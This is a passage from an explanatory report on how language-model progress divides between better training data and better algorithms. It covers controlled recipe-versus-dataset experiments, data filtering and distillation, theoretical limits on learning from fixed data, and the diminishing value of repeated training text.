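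As a check, Byrnes looked at the cost of training nanochat, which Karpathy built to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy reports that training nanochat takes three hours on eight H100 chips and costs about $73. He estimates that OpenAI's original run took a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips and cost about $43,000. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving roughly every nine months. That is close to the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for compute, but Byrnes divides the cost reduction as follows.

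| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Better training data | 8× | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Fuller use of the hardware | 2.5× | 14% |

Only the total and the fall in hardware prices have outside support. He takes the price decline from Epoch AI's figure of 30 percent a year. He did not test the other numbers, which he chose to show that his account could fit the total. A split with 10 for algorithms and 4 for data would fit equally well. He thinks better data must have mattered because nanochat learned from a carefully selected collection of educational text, while GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit. Training nanochat on GPT-2's kind of data would test this directly.

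Readers of the post objected that Byrnes relied too heavily on a short list of innovations. One reader listed more than a dozen methods that the experiments had not covered, drawn from recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and estimated that Muon alone gave a gain of about 2 times. Gundlach replied that their paper only covers methods up to 2023 and that he considers several of the later ones important. Byrnes first estimated the gain from core algorithms at 3 to 5 times, then raised the estimate to 10 times after these comments.

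In the speedrun, the number of operations needed to match GPT-2 fell 27- to 41-fold by the estimates METR cites, so even a factor of 10 may be too low for small models. But some of that drop since 2019 may come from better training text, and some comes from tricks that work only at that size. Byrnes's figure also leaves out the two improvements whose benefits grew most with scale. Even if he is right that the core algorithm has changed little since 2018, the efficiency of the largest models relative to LSTMs could have kept rising quickly.

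## Controlled tests that vary data and algorithms separately

Byrnes guessed that better training text was the largest reason nanochat cost so little to train. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he credits the idea to Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who argued in August 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Millidge wants forecasters to count data separately from algorithms because, in his experience, very few changes to algorithms have had a massive effect. The main exception he names is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which depends heavily on the problems developers choose.

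Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. He considers their architectures and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tests people use to compare models. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. He likens the gains to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores.

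Millidge says he is fairly sure of this from experience but presents no detailed evidence. Qwen3's dataset was also bigger than Llama 2's, which normally means more training compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate text quality. Ho, in his Epoch AI post, calls Millidge's argument the best one for the data explanation but doubts that it works quantitatively. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast software progress. But capabilities improved over the year before Ho's post without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains that more easily than methods whose value grows with scale.

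Comparing finished models rarely shows whether data or algorithms caused a gain. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on Byrnes's post, a reader gives the example of DeepMind's Gopher. This 2021 model matched the scores of two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, with about a tenth of the compute. The reader offered this as a large gain that did not come from distillation or synthetic text. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. The models differed in both their text and their training recipes, so either could explain the result.

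### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Millidge proposed training an architecture from 2022 and one from 2025 on datasets from both years, with the same compute each time. He expected the datasets to account for most of the difference. In September 2026, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published a larger version of this experiment, with seven recipes and seven datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025.

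A recipe here is the architecture, optimiser and training settings of a published open model. The first recipe is GPT-2's and the last is that of OLMo 2, whose developers released all their data and code. The first dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. The last is UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and went through much more elaborate filtering.

Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations once at 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To measure how performance rises with compute, they also trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, at least three times each. At each budget they looked for the best balance between parameters and tokens. They used the same tokeniser and passage length for every model. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because the training text varied and loss on a fixed text would have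 been an unfair measure.

They then converted scores into compute by plotting score against training compute for the old and new datasets and comparing the two curves. Suppose the old dataset gives a certain score at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and matching that score with the new dataset takes at least 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The compute multiplier is then 10¹⁹ divided by 8.3 × 10¹⁷, or 12. Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain starts from the new method's score instead. The two procedures give the same result if the curves are parallel. Otherwise, the result depends on the score at which the researcher compares them.

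| Changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45× to 1.57× |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19× to 1.29× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two separate gains. The newer datasets helped because they contained better text rather than more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, which is fewer than OpenWebText contains.

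Patel and Han also report that the effects of recipe and dataset are mostly independent. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and another for the dataset explains 88 percent of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. The other 12 percent includes noise as well as any interaction between recipe and dataset.

In units of compute, however, the gains overlap a great deal. The separate gains of 12.0 times from the dataset and 3.7 times from the recipe multiply to 44. That is about three times the gain from changing both together, which is about 15 times (a yearly rate of 1.57 compounded over six years). Effects that add up in scores multiply in compute only if all the curves are parallel straight lines on a log scale, and these probably are not. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, upgrading the recipe after the dataset multiplies the gain by only about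 1.25, while upgrading the dataset after the recipe multiplies it by about 4. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley method does, would give data about 72 percent of the credit.

### Limits of the experiment

The result depends on which test is used. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that mixes 22 sources, including scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think much of that material did little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They expect tests of coding or problem-solving to give very different results. The Pile's poor result also lends some support to Byrnes's explanation of Gopher's advantage, because Cerebras-GPT and Pythia were both trained on the Pile.

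Limited tuning is another weakness. Patel and Han searched mainly for the best peak learning rate. They tried different values for five combinations of model size and training length, then used a formula to set the rate for the rest. For OLMo 2 they used its developers' published settings, which already covered small models. They warn that the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars. One newer recipe, NeoX, did worse than GPT-2's at 10¹⁹ FLOP, though it did better at the smaller budgets.

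The experiment also leaves out much of what developers improved over these years. It covers only pre-training and does not measure gains from better tokenisers, handling longer passages or making finished models cheaper to run. These omissions partly explain why the combined rate of 1.57 times a year is so far below the threefold estimate from historical records. The experiment also omits synthetic text and material written by human experts. Most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and selecting better from a fixed archive can improve the data only up to a point.

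Patel and Han's most important caveat is that the experiment was small. Its largest budget was 10¹⁹ FLOP, while *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts the largest pre-training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 million times as much. Much research on models aims to make such runs possible by keeping training stable and preventing chips from running out of memory. Small tests undervalue this work, because an old recipe that would fail on a large cluster can still do well at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han also suspect that small tests overvalue clean data, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text.

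### Data filters as compute grows

DataComp-LM, a public testbed from 2024, is roughly the reverse of the NanoGPT speedrun, because it varies the data and keeps the training method fixed. In its filtering contest, participants try to select the best training set from a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. DataComp-LM found that models with 400 million parameters can help show which training sets are better, so improving data by trial and error takes much less compute. The testbed's own selection, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 3.8 trillion tokens, or about 1.6 percent of the pool.

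A strict filter like this improves the average page but leaves fewer pages, so a developer with enough compute has to train on them repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested this trade-off with models that learn from captioned pictures. In the shortest runs, keeping the top 10 to 20 percent of the data worked best and keeping the top 40 percent worked worst. As runs grew longer, up to 20 times the length, looser filters overtook the strict ones because examples became less useful with repetition.

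Mohri and colleagues tested whether language models need filtered training data at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the DataComp-LM pool and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words | 50.4% |
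| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Pages that also pass checks for duplicates and quality | 2.1% |

Mohri and colleagues trained models of several sizes on an unfiltered sample of text and on five filtered versions of it, making many passes if necessary, and measured loss on three other collections of text. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never seemed likely to do better on unfiltered text than on the first four filtered versions. The fifth, DCLM-Baseline, was at a disadvantage because it kept only 2.1 percent of the sample, or 14 million tokens. But it still did worse than the unfiltered sample in another test that gave it 100 million tokens.

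Mohri and colleagues added pages whose words they had shuffled into random order, up to eight times as much text as the original sample. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except at the largest amount, where training stopped before the model had caught up. Shuffled pages still show which words tend to occur together. Even strings of random letters, which lack this information, did little harm to the larger models.

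False statements are more dangerous than noise. Mohri and colleagues describe a simple model of the problem in which a language model answers a question by counting the answers in similar training text. Let p be the share of that text with the right answer, w the share of the wrong text that the filter keeps, and r the share of the right text that it keeps. The filter then lowers the loss by

−ln(p + (1 − p) × w/r)

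If a filter keeps 10 percent of the wrong text and 50 percent of the right text, it lowers the loss by 0.51 when half of the original text is right, but by only 0.08 when 90 percent is right. A very strict filter that throws away nearly all the right text can raise the loss. In a small search of Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one. This suggests that filtering for accuracy would gain little in those subjects.

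These results do not mean that developers should stop filtering now. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text gave better results, three passes with a 2-billion-token sample and ten with a 10-billion-token sample. Extending the trend to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest runs. The estimate was similar under two different assumptions about how long developers would train. But the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in the size of the pool, and the experiments did not include mixture-of-experts models, synthetic text or post-training.

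The gain from filtering therefore seems to shrink with scale, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows. Forethought draws the same contrast. If the pattern holds for the datasets that Patel and Han used, the share of the gains credited to data at 10¹⁹ FLOP is probably too high for the largest models. But the two experiments involved different comparisons. Patel and Han compared OpenWebText, which is already filtered, with a better selection when text was plentiful, while Mohri and colleagues compared filtered with unfiltered text when both were scarce enough to need repeating.

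Data selection can also change how quickly a model improves with compute. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filters that remove material on a chosen topic so that models don't learn it. The paper estimates how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on that topic. Filtered models improved more slowly with compute on the removed topic, so the handicap grew with the size of the training run. A filter can therefore reduce the compute needed to learn one subject while increasing the compute needed to learn another.

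### Distillation and text written by models

The tests so far chose among existing text. Developers also use one model to make training material for another. In distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Ordinary training tells a model only which token came next. If a passage reads "she poured a cup of" and the next word is "tea", the teacher might also give high probabilities to "coffee" and "water". The student's error on each token is

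−Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The student gets more information from each passage than it would from the text alone, so it seems to learn from less data. But it is relying on what the teacher learned from a training run of its own.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested when distillation saves compute. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training stayed below a limit that grew with the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always did at least as well.

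The compute saved by distillation depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. Suppose a student takes 10²² FLOP to train, its teacher took 10²⁴, and ordinary training would need 10²³ to produce an equally good small model. Distillation uses a tenth of the compute of ordinary training if only the student's training is counted, but about ten times as much if the teacher's is included. If the developer uses the same teacher for many students and divides its training compute among them, distillation saves compute once there are at least twelve students, ignoring the compute needed to run the teacher.

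Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher model's effect on its student depends on the teacher's loss, regardless of the mix of size and training that produced it. Lowering that loss improves the student up to a point, after which the teacher's predictions become too hard to imitate and the student gets worse.

Training on text written by models creates the same accounting problem, but it is harder to see. A large model can write textbooks, exercises or worked solutions, and a smaller model can then train on them as ordinary text. Millidge and Ho both mention Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what this can achieve. The smaller model's training compute omits the compute used to generate the text. Byrnes describes another variant, in which developers train a model to quickly give the answers that a model reached after long reasoning. He thinks distillation is the main reason the price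 of running a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold a year.

A small developer who can use someone else's teacher model does save compute. But counting that saving as progress across the whole field treats compute that another developer has already spent as an improvement in software. Reinforcement learning further blurs the boundary between these sources of progress. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by Patel, describes it as a way of generating synthetic data, since developers spend large amounts of compute to find successful answers and then train the model to produce them.

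### The argument from fast catch-up

Patel's essay also cites how quickly weaker developers catch up as evidence that data drives progress. A developer can collect good training data by sending questions to a rival's public service and saving the answers, but it can't get the rival's training tricks or small architecture refinements that way. Patel argues that catching up would have been harder if those tricks and refinements were driving most of the progress.

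The gap looks short on general measures. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index. Its earlier estimate was three months. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks may not measure the cyber capabilities Amodei meant.

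Other tests show a longer gap. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though open models may have done worse on private tests partly because outside companies hosted them badly. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, described on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. A larger gap on unfamiliar tests could arise because followers copy data for well-known skills or because they tune their models to public benchmarks.

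Compute probably doesn't explain how the followers keep up. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The followers must be getting more from each operation, through better data or better methods that they copied or invented.

Patel's argument does not distinguish between these, because methods spread too. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and its rivals work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. Distillation speeds up this cycle but is only part of it. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also published many of their training methods, so other laboratories can read about some improvements instead of inferring them.

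Even if every follower caught up purely by copying data, that would explain only the followers' progress. A leader might build a better model through a new algorithm or a much larger training run, and a rival could still learn from that model's answers. Fast catch-up is therefore reasonable evidence that recorded answers can transfer much of a model's ability, but it provides little evidence about how the leading model acquired that ability.

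### Better data and better learners

In Patel and Han's experiment, training with GPT-2's recipe on a newer dataset greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given score, although the learning algorithm stayed the same. This is evidence against the view that progress requires ever more data. It doesn't show that systems have become better at learning, because people and the classifiers they built selected the data before training began.

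A simple measure of sample efficiency would not distinguish better data from better algorithms. With the usual balance between parameters and tokens, a 12-fold saving in compute means that a model needs about 3.5 times (√12) fewer tokens to reach the same score. Someone who counted only tokens would conclude that the model had become a more efficient learner, even though the gain came from better training data.

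The fairer test keeps the dataset the same and changes the recipe. In that test, six years of published recipes produced a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency. This means the number of tokens a small model needed for these benchmarks fell by a factor of about 1.9, or about 10 percent a year.

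## Theory: how much any learner can get from a fixed dataset

An algorithm much better than the recipes Patel and Han tested might need far fewer tokens, but the reduction has a limit because a dataset contains limited information about whatever produced it.

### Limits on every algorithm

The floor E in the scaling law is an estimate of the text's entropy, the average loss of a predictor that assigns every continuation its true probability. Even that predictor cannot determine which name will follow "My sister's name is". In the corrected formula, E is about 1.82, so the predictor would typically give the right token a probability of 16 percent.

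According to the formula, perfect use of Chinchilla's training text could have lowered its loss by at most 0.075, the size of its data penalty. That is nearly three times the predicted difference between Chinchilla and Gopher, which was 0.026. But E is an extrapolation from fitted curves, and it may include patterns that a very different kind of learner could find.

The data-processing inequality limits what anyone can gain by working on data after collecting it. Let W be the thing someone wants to learn about, X the data, and Y anything computed from X. Then

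I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Filtering, summarising and training a network are all ways of computing Y from X. If a set of medical records holds no clue to the patients' blood types, no analysis of the records will reveal them.

A biased coin shows how a fixed dataset limits accuracy. Suppose the coin lands heads with unknown probability p and is tossed n times. The natural estimate of p is the share of heads, which has a typical error of √(p(1−p)/n). If p is near one half, the error is about 5 percentage points after 100 tosses and 0.5 points after 10,000. No method does much better across all possible values of p, however much computing power it uses, because the number of heads contains all the information the tosses provide about p. Someone who always guesses one half will be exactly right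 about a fair coin, but that accuracy comes from an assumption rather than from the tosses.

### How assumptions replace data

Learning theory has a simple formula for how much data an assumption can save. Suppose a learner has a list of |H| hypotheses, one of which is correct, and picks any hypothesis that agrees with all the examples so far. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases survives m independent examples with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that any such hypothesis survives is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

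m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a learner choosing among 2^20 hypotheses (about a million) needs at most about 1,690 examples. If it can narrow the list to 2^5, or 32, before seeing any data, it needs at most about 650. Each halving of the list lowers this upper bound by about 69 examples.

The saving depends on keeping the correct hypothesis on the list. If the learner has discarded it, more data may rule out all 32 that remain, but the learner still cannot choose the correct one.

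The no-free-lunch theorem extends this point to all learners. Suppose a learner has to label a new input as 0 or 1. For every world in which the right label is 0, there is another that matches it on all the training examples but in which the right label is 1, so a learner that is right in one is wrong in the other. Every algorithm therefore has the same error on inputs it has not seen, averaged over all possible worlds.

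Some algorithms are still better in practice, because real problems share regularities and are not a random sample of all possible problems. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same operation at every position, so it does not have to learn a pattern separately for each place it might appear. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, mention artificial languages in which this helps convolutional networks outperform Transformers when data is limited, but caution that the advantage may not carry over to natural language. Applying the same operation everywhere would hurt performance on data where a pattern's meaning depended entirely on its position.

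### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner whose main assumption is that simple explanations are more likely. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then combines the programs' predictions using these weights.

This learner has a remarkable guarantee. Suppose the data is a sequence of bits whose true probabilities some program can compute, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. At each step, the learner's error is the difference between its probability for the next bit and the true one. The expected sum of the squared errors, over an infinitely long sequence, is at most

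(ln 2 / 2) × K

For K = 1,000, the sum is at most 347. On average, no more than about 34,700 predictions can be off by 0.1 or more, however long the sequence runs. The guarantee does not remove randomness in the data, so the ideal learner would still guess only about half of a fair coin's tosses correctly.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. The computer would have to find all the programs that reproduce the data, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the next bit. Program length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters with unlimited data but can decide the result when data is scarce. A language with built-in commands for physics would make physical explanations short, so even the ideal learner depends on a prior assumption.

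### "That Alien Message"

*That Alien Message*, an essay Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI published in May 2008, makes perhaps the boldest informal claim about how much can be learned from little data. In the story, a large team of cryptographers and physicists studies a transmission from space bit by bit. They notice that it nearly repeats after 16,384 bits and that neighbouring groups of 32 bits are similar, and begin to work out that it is a picture. Yudkowsky argues that such a team could infer something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. In his view, Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but was still extremely inefficient compared with what is possible.

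Yudkowsky goes further and claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame and be seriously considering it, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, an essay by a computational physicist, calls this passage "wrong, or at least misleading" if the superintelligence has no other information.

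The claim combines thinking of a hypothesis with having good reason to believe it. Solomonoff's learner has every computable theory on its list before it sees any data, but it needs data to have good reason to believe one of them, and three frames provide very little. Three positions at equal intervals are enough to calculate an acceleration, but any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly, so they can't test whether the acceleration really is constant. For an apple near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to record. Newton's law is also much shorter to write down, so a learner that prefers simpler theories will favour it until it has better measurements.

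Defenders of the claim have pointed to early programs that made scientific discoveries. In *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a commenter argues that if such programs solve simple problems far more efficiently than people do, a superintelligence is more likely to solve hard ones. That is a reason to expect a superintelligence to use evidence better than human scientists do, but three frames would still contain the same amount of evidence. The story of the transmission is more plausible because its team already knows a great deal about pictures, codes and physics, which leaves far fewer hypotheses to consider.

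### Gains from computing on data already collected

A learner with limited computing power can keep improving without new data. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess without any human games. It started from the rules and a short learning algorithm, played against itself, and trained on the results. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules and algorithm are simple to describe, yet the finished network stores megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

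AlphaZero's learning from self-play is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because everything it learned is a consequence of the rules of chess. Those rules already determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited computing power could work it out from them alone. AlphaZero's computing power is limited, so it benefits from storing general lessons from the games it has played. Self-play works less well where nobody can write down the rules, as in medicine, because a program cannot use it to find out how patients respond to a new drug.

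The usual measures of information don't capture these gains because they are defined for an observer with unlimited computing power. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes an earlier alternative, predictive V-information, which counts only the information that a given family of models can use. Processing data can increase this usable information by making hidden structure explicit. Decrypting a file, for instance, adds a great deal of usable information for anyone except an observer who could break the code instantly, who gains nothing. Synthetic data and repeated training on the same text can help for similar reasons.

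Limits on computing can also raise the amount of data a learner needs. Finzi and colleagues cite a proof by Ran Raz about parity problems. In these problems, each example is a random string of n bits, labelled according to whether a secret subset of its positions contains an odd number of ones. A learner that can store slightly more than n examples, which takes about n² bits of memory, can find the subset by solving a set of equations. But Raz proved that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than n² needs exponentially many examples. So two learners that start from the same assumptions can need vastly different amounts of data because one has more memory.

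### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much structure a limited learner can find in a dataset. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

length of P + expected value of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. For the best program, the first term is called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the second is called time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure the learner can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly maximal time-bounded entropy, even though a short program produced it.

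They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models learned to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates from a random start.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Regular and periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Too irregular to predict | High | Low |
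| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

All three datasets came from equally short programs and took the same amount of compute to produce, but the models could learn much only from the rule 54 data. In another test with rule 54, models at first learned increasingly complicated shortcuts as compute grew. Above a certain compute budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, probably because it had learned the simple rule itself. The measured epiplexity then fell abruptly.

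The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games written as the moves followed by the final board, and others on games with the final board first. Predicting moves from the final board is harder, so the board-first models had a higher loss, but their data also had higher epiplexity. After further training, the board-first models matched the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. A lower loss therefore does not always mean that a model has learned more.

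In practice, researchers can estimate epiplexity from the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. If the data follows the usual scaling law and compute is unlimited, the estimate for a dataset of D tokens is

β/(1−β) × B × D^(1−β)

With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a trillion tokens of text would contain about 9 gigabytes of learnable structure and about 340 gigabytes of detail that still looks random. Ten times as much text would contain only about 4.3 times as much structure. These figures are very rough because the constant B is uncertain.

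This estimate is better suited to comparing datasets than algorithms. An algorithm that halved B would learn faster from the same text and predict it better, yet the formula would halve the estimated epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee good results on a particular task, since the structure may be irrelevant to that task. But they found some evidence that epiplexity helps identify useful text. In an earlier experiment, selecting data on which loss fell quickly had improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's results on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues found that the selected data also had higher epiplexity.

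### What determines the scaling exponents

The bounds so far limit what a learner can achieve but don't predict how quickly real networks improve with more data. In the scaling law, that rate depends on B and the exponent β. Several theories derive β from properties of the data. If they are right, a better algorithm could change β only to a limited extent.

One theory treats examples as points on a surface with d dimensions. A network predicts a new point from the examples near it, so its error depends on how close they are. Halving the typical distance takes 2^d times as many examples. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) used this reasoning to predict that the exponent relating error to model size should be about 4/d. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the number of examples. Networks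 trained on artificial data with a known d closely matched the prediction, but the relationship was less clear for real images.

Bahri and colleagues also found that adding noise to pictures changed the exponent a lot, while merging the categories the network had to tell apart did not. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task. The network's design also affected the exponent. Wider networks had larger exponents, up to a point, and networks that learned their own features improved faster with scale than those with random features.

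Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, instead suppose that a network learns separate skills, or "quanta", in order of how often they are useful. If the k-th skill is useful in a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), and a network needs τ relevant examples to learn a skill, then it learns roughly (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) skills from D examples. The gap between the loss and its floor shrinks in proportion to D^(−α/(α+1)). The loss averaged over many skills falls smoothly even if the network learns each skill suddenly.

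This worked as predicted on an artificial task made of 500 separate problems. For language, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 predictions by a small model into apparent skills. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, while their theory predicted −1.08, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. The theory also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, but in Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula the exponent for data is slightly larger (0.366 against 0.348).

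Cagnetta and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for language. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and in a small dataset, random noise hides weak relationships. The noise shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tokens, as it does for the coin, so more data lets a model use words from further back. If the strength of the relationship between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−c), and the gap between the uncertainty about the next token and its floor shrinks as n^(−g) when the model can see n earlier tokens, the exponent for data should be g/(2c).

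They measured g and c on two collections of text and predicted exponents of 0.185 for simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, without fitting either to the scaling curves. Transformers trained on the same texts improved at rates consistent with these predictions over most of the range tested. However, the models were small and had only enough data to make use of a few tens of earlier tokens. Whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens is unknown.

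If these theories are right, many improvements in algorithms would lower B but leave β unchanged. In Michaud and colleagues' model, an algorithm that needed half as many examples per skill would have the same effect as doubling the data, at every scale. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep networks may have the same exponent on a given text but different values of B, and that shallow networks have much worse exponents. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern for compute. As compute increased, old and new Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, but LSTMs improved more slowly.

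A new kind of learner with a larger β would have a bigger advantage on larger datasets. Raising β from 0.366 to 0.40, with B unchanged, would be equivalent to having about 7 times the data at a billion tokens and 13 times at a trillion, whereas halving B is equivalent to multiplying the data by the same factor at any scale. Cagnetta and colleagues think such learners may exist, because convolutional networks outperform the theory's prediction on some artificial languages, but nobody has yet shown one for natural language.

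## Experiments that train repeatedly on a fixed dataset

Researchers can look for algorithms that learn more from the same text by fixing the amount of text, allowing almost unlimited compute and measuring how low the loss goes. These experiments test the claim about learning from little data more directly than compute-equivalent gains do. They are also useful in practice, because developers' compute is growing much faster than the supply of human-written text.

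### The supply of human text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while pre-training compute grows fourfold each year. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, four times the compute requires a model twice as large and twice as many tokens. Demand for text would therefore double every year, far faster than the supply grows.

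By a rough calculation, the shortage could already have begun for the largest pre-training runs. These use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a dense model trained with that much compute at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 41 trillion tokens. The DataComp-LM pool from Common Crawl contains 240 trillion, but filtering rules like RefinedWeb's, which kept 13 percent of a sample, would leave only about 31 trillion. If the compute used by the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would need more than the whole unfiltered pool in about two and a half years.

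The date is uncertain because Common Crawl does not contain everything people have written, and developers don't all follow the 20-to-1 ratio. It also depends on how strictly they filter the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Text is already scarce in most other languages. After filtering, a standard web collection has only around 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

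### The value of a repeated token

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, to find out how much this helps. They kept the form of the Chinchilla scaling law but replaced the number of tokens with the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

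U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. R* is a constant, estimated at about 15, that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. When R is small, the effective amount of data, D′, is close to the total number of tokens processed. As R grows, D′ levels off at U × (1 + R*), or about 16 times the unique text.

The table applies the formula to a dataset of 100 billion unique tokens.

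| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Value compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion | 93% |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 66% |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion | 37% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.6 trillion | Approaches 0% |

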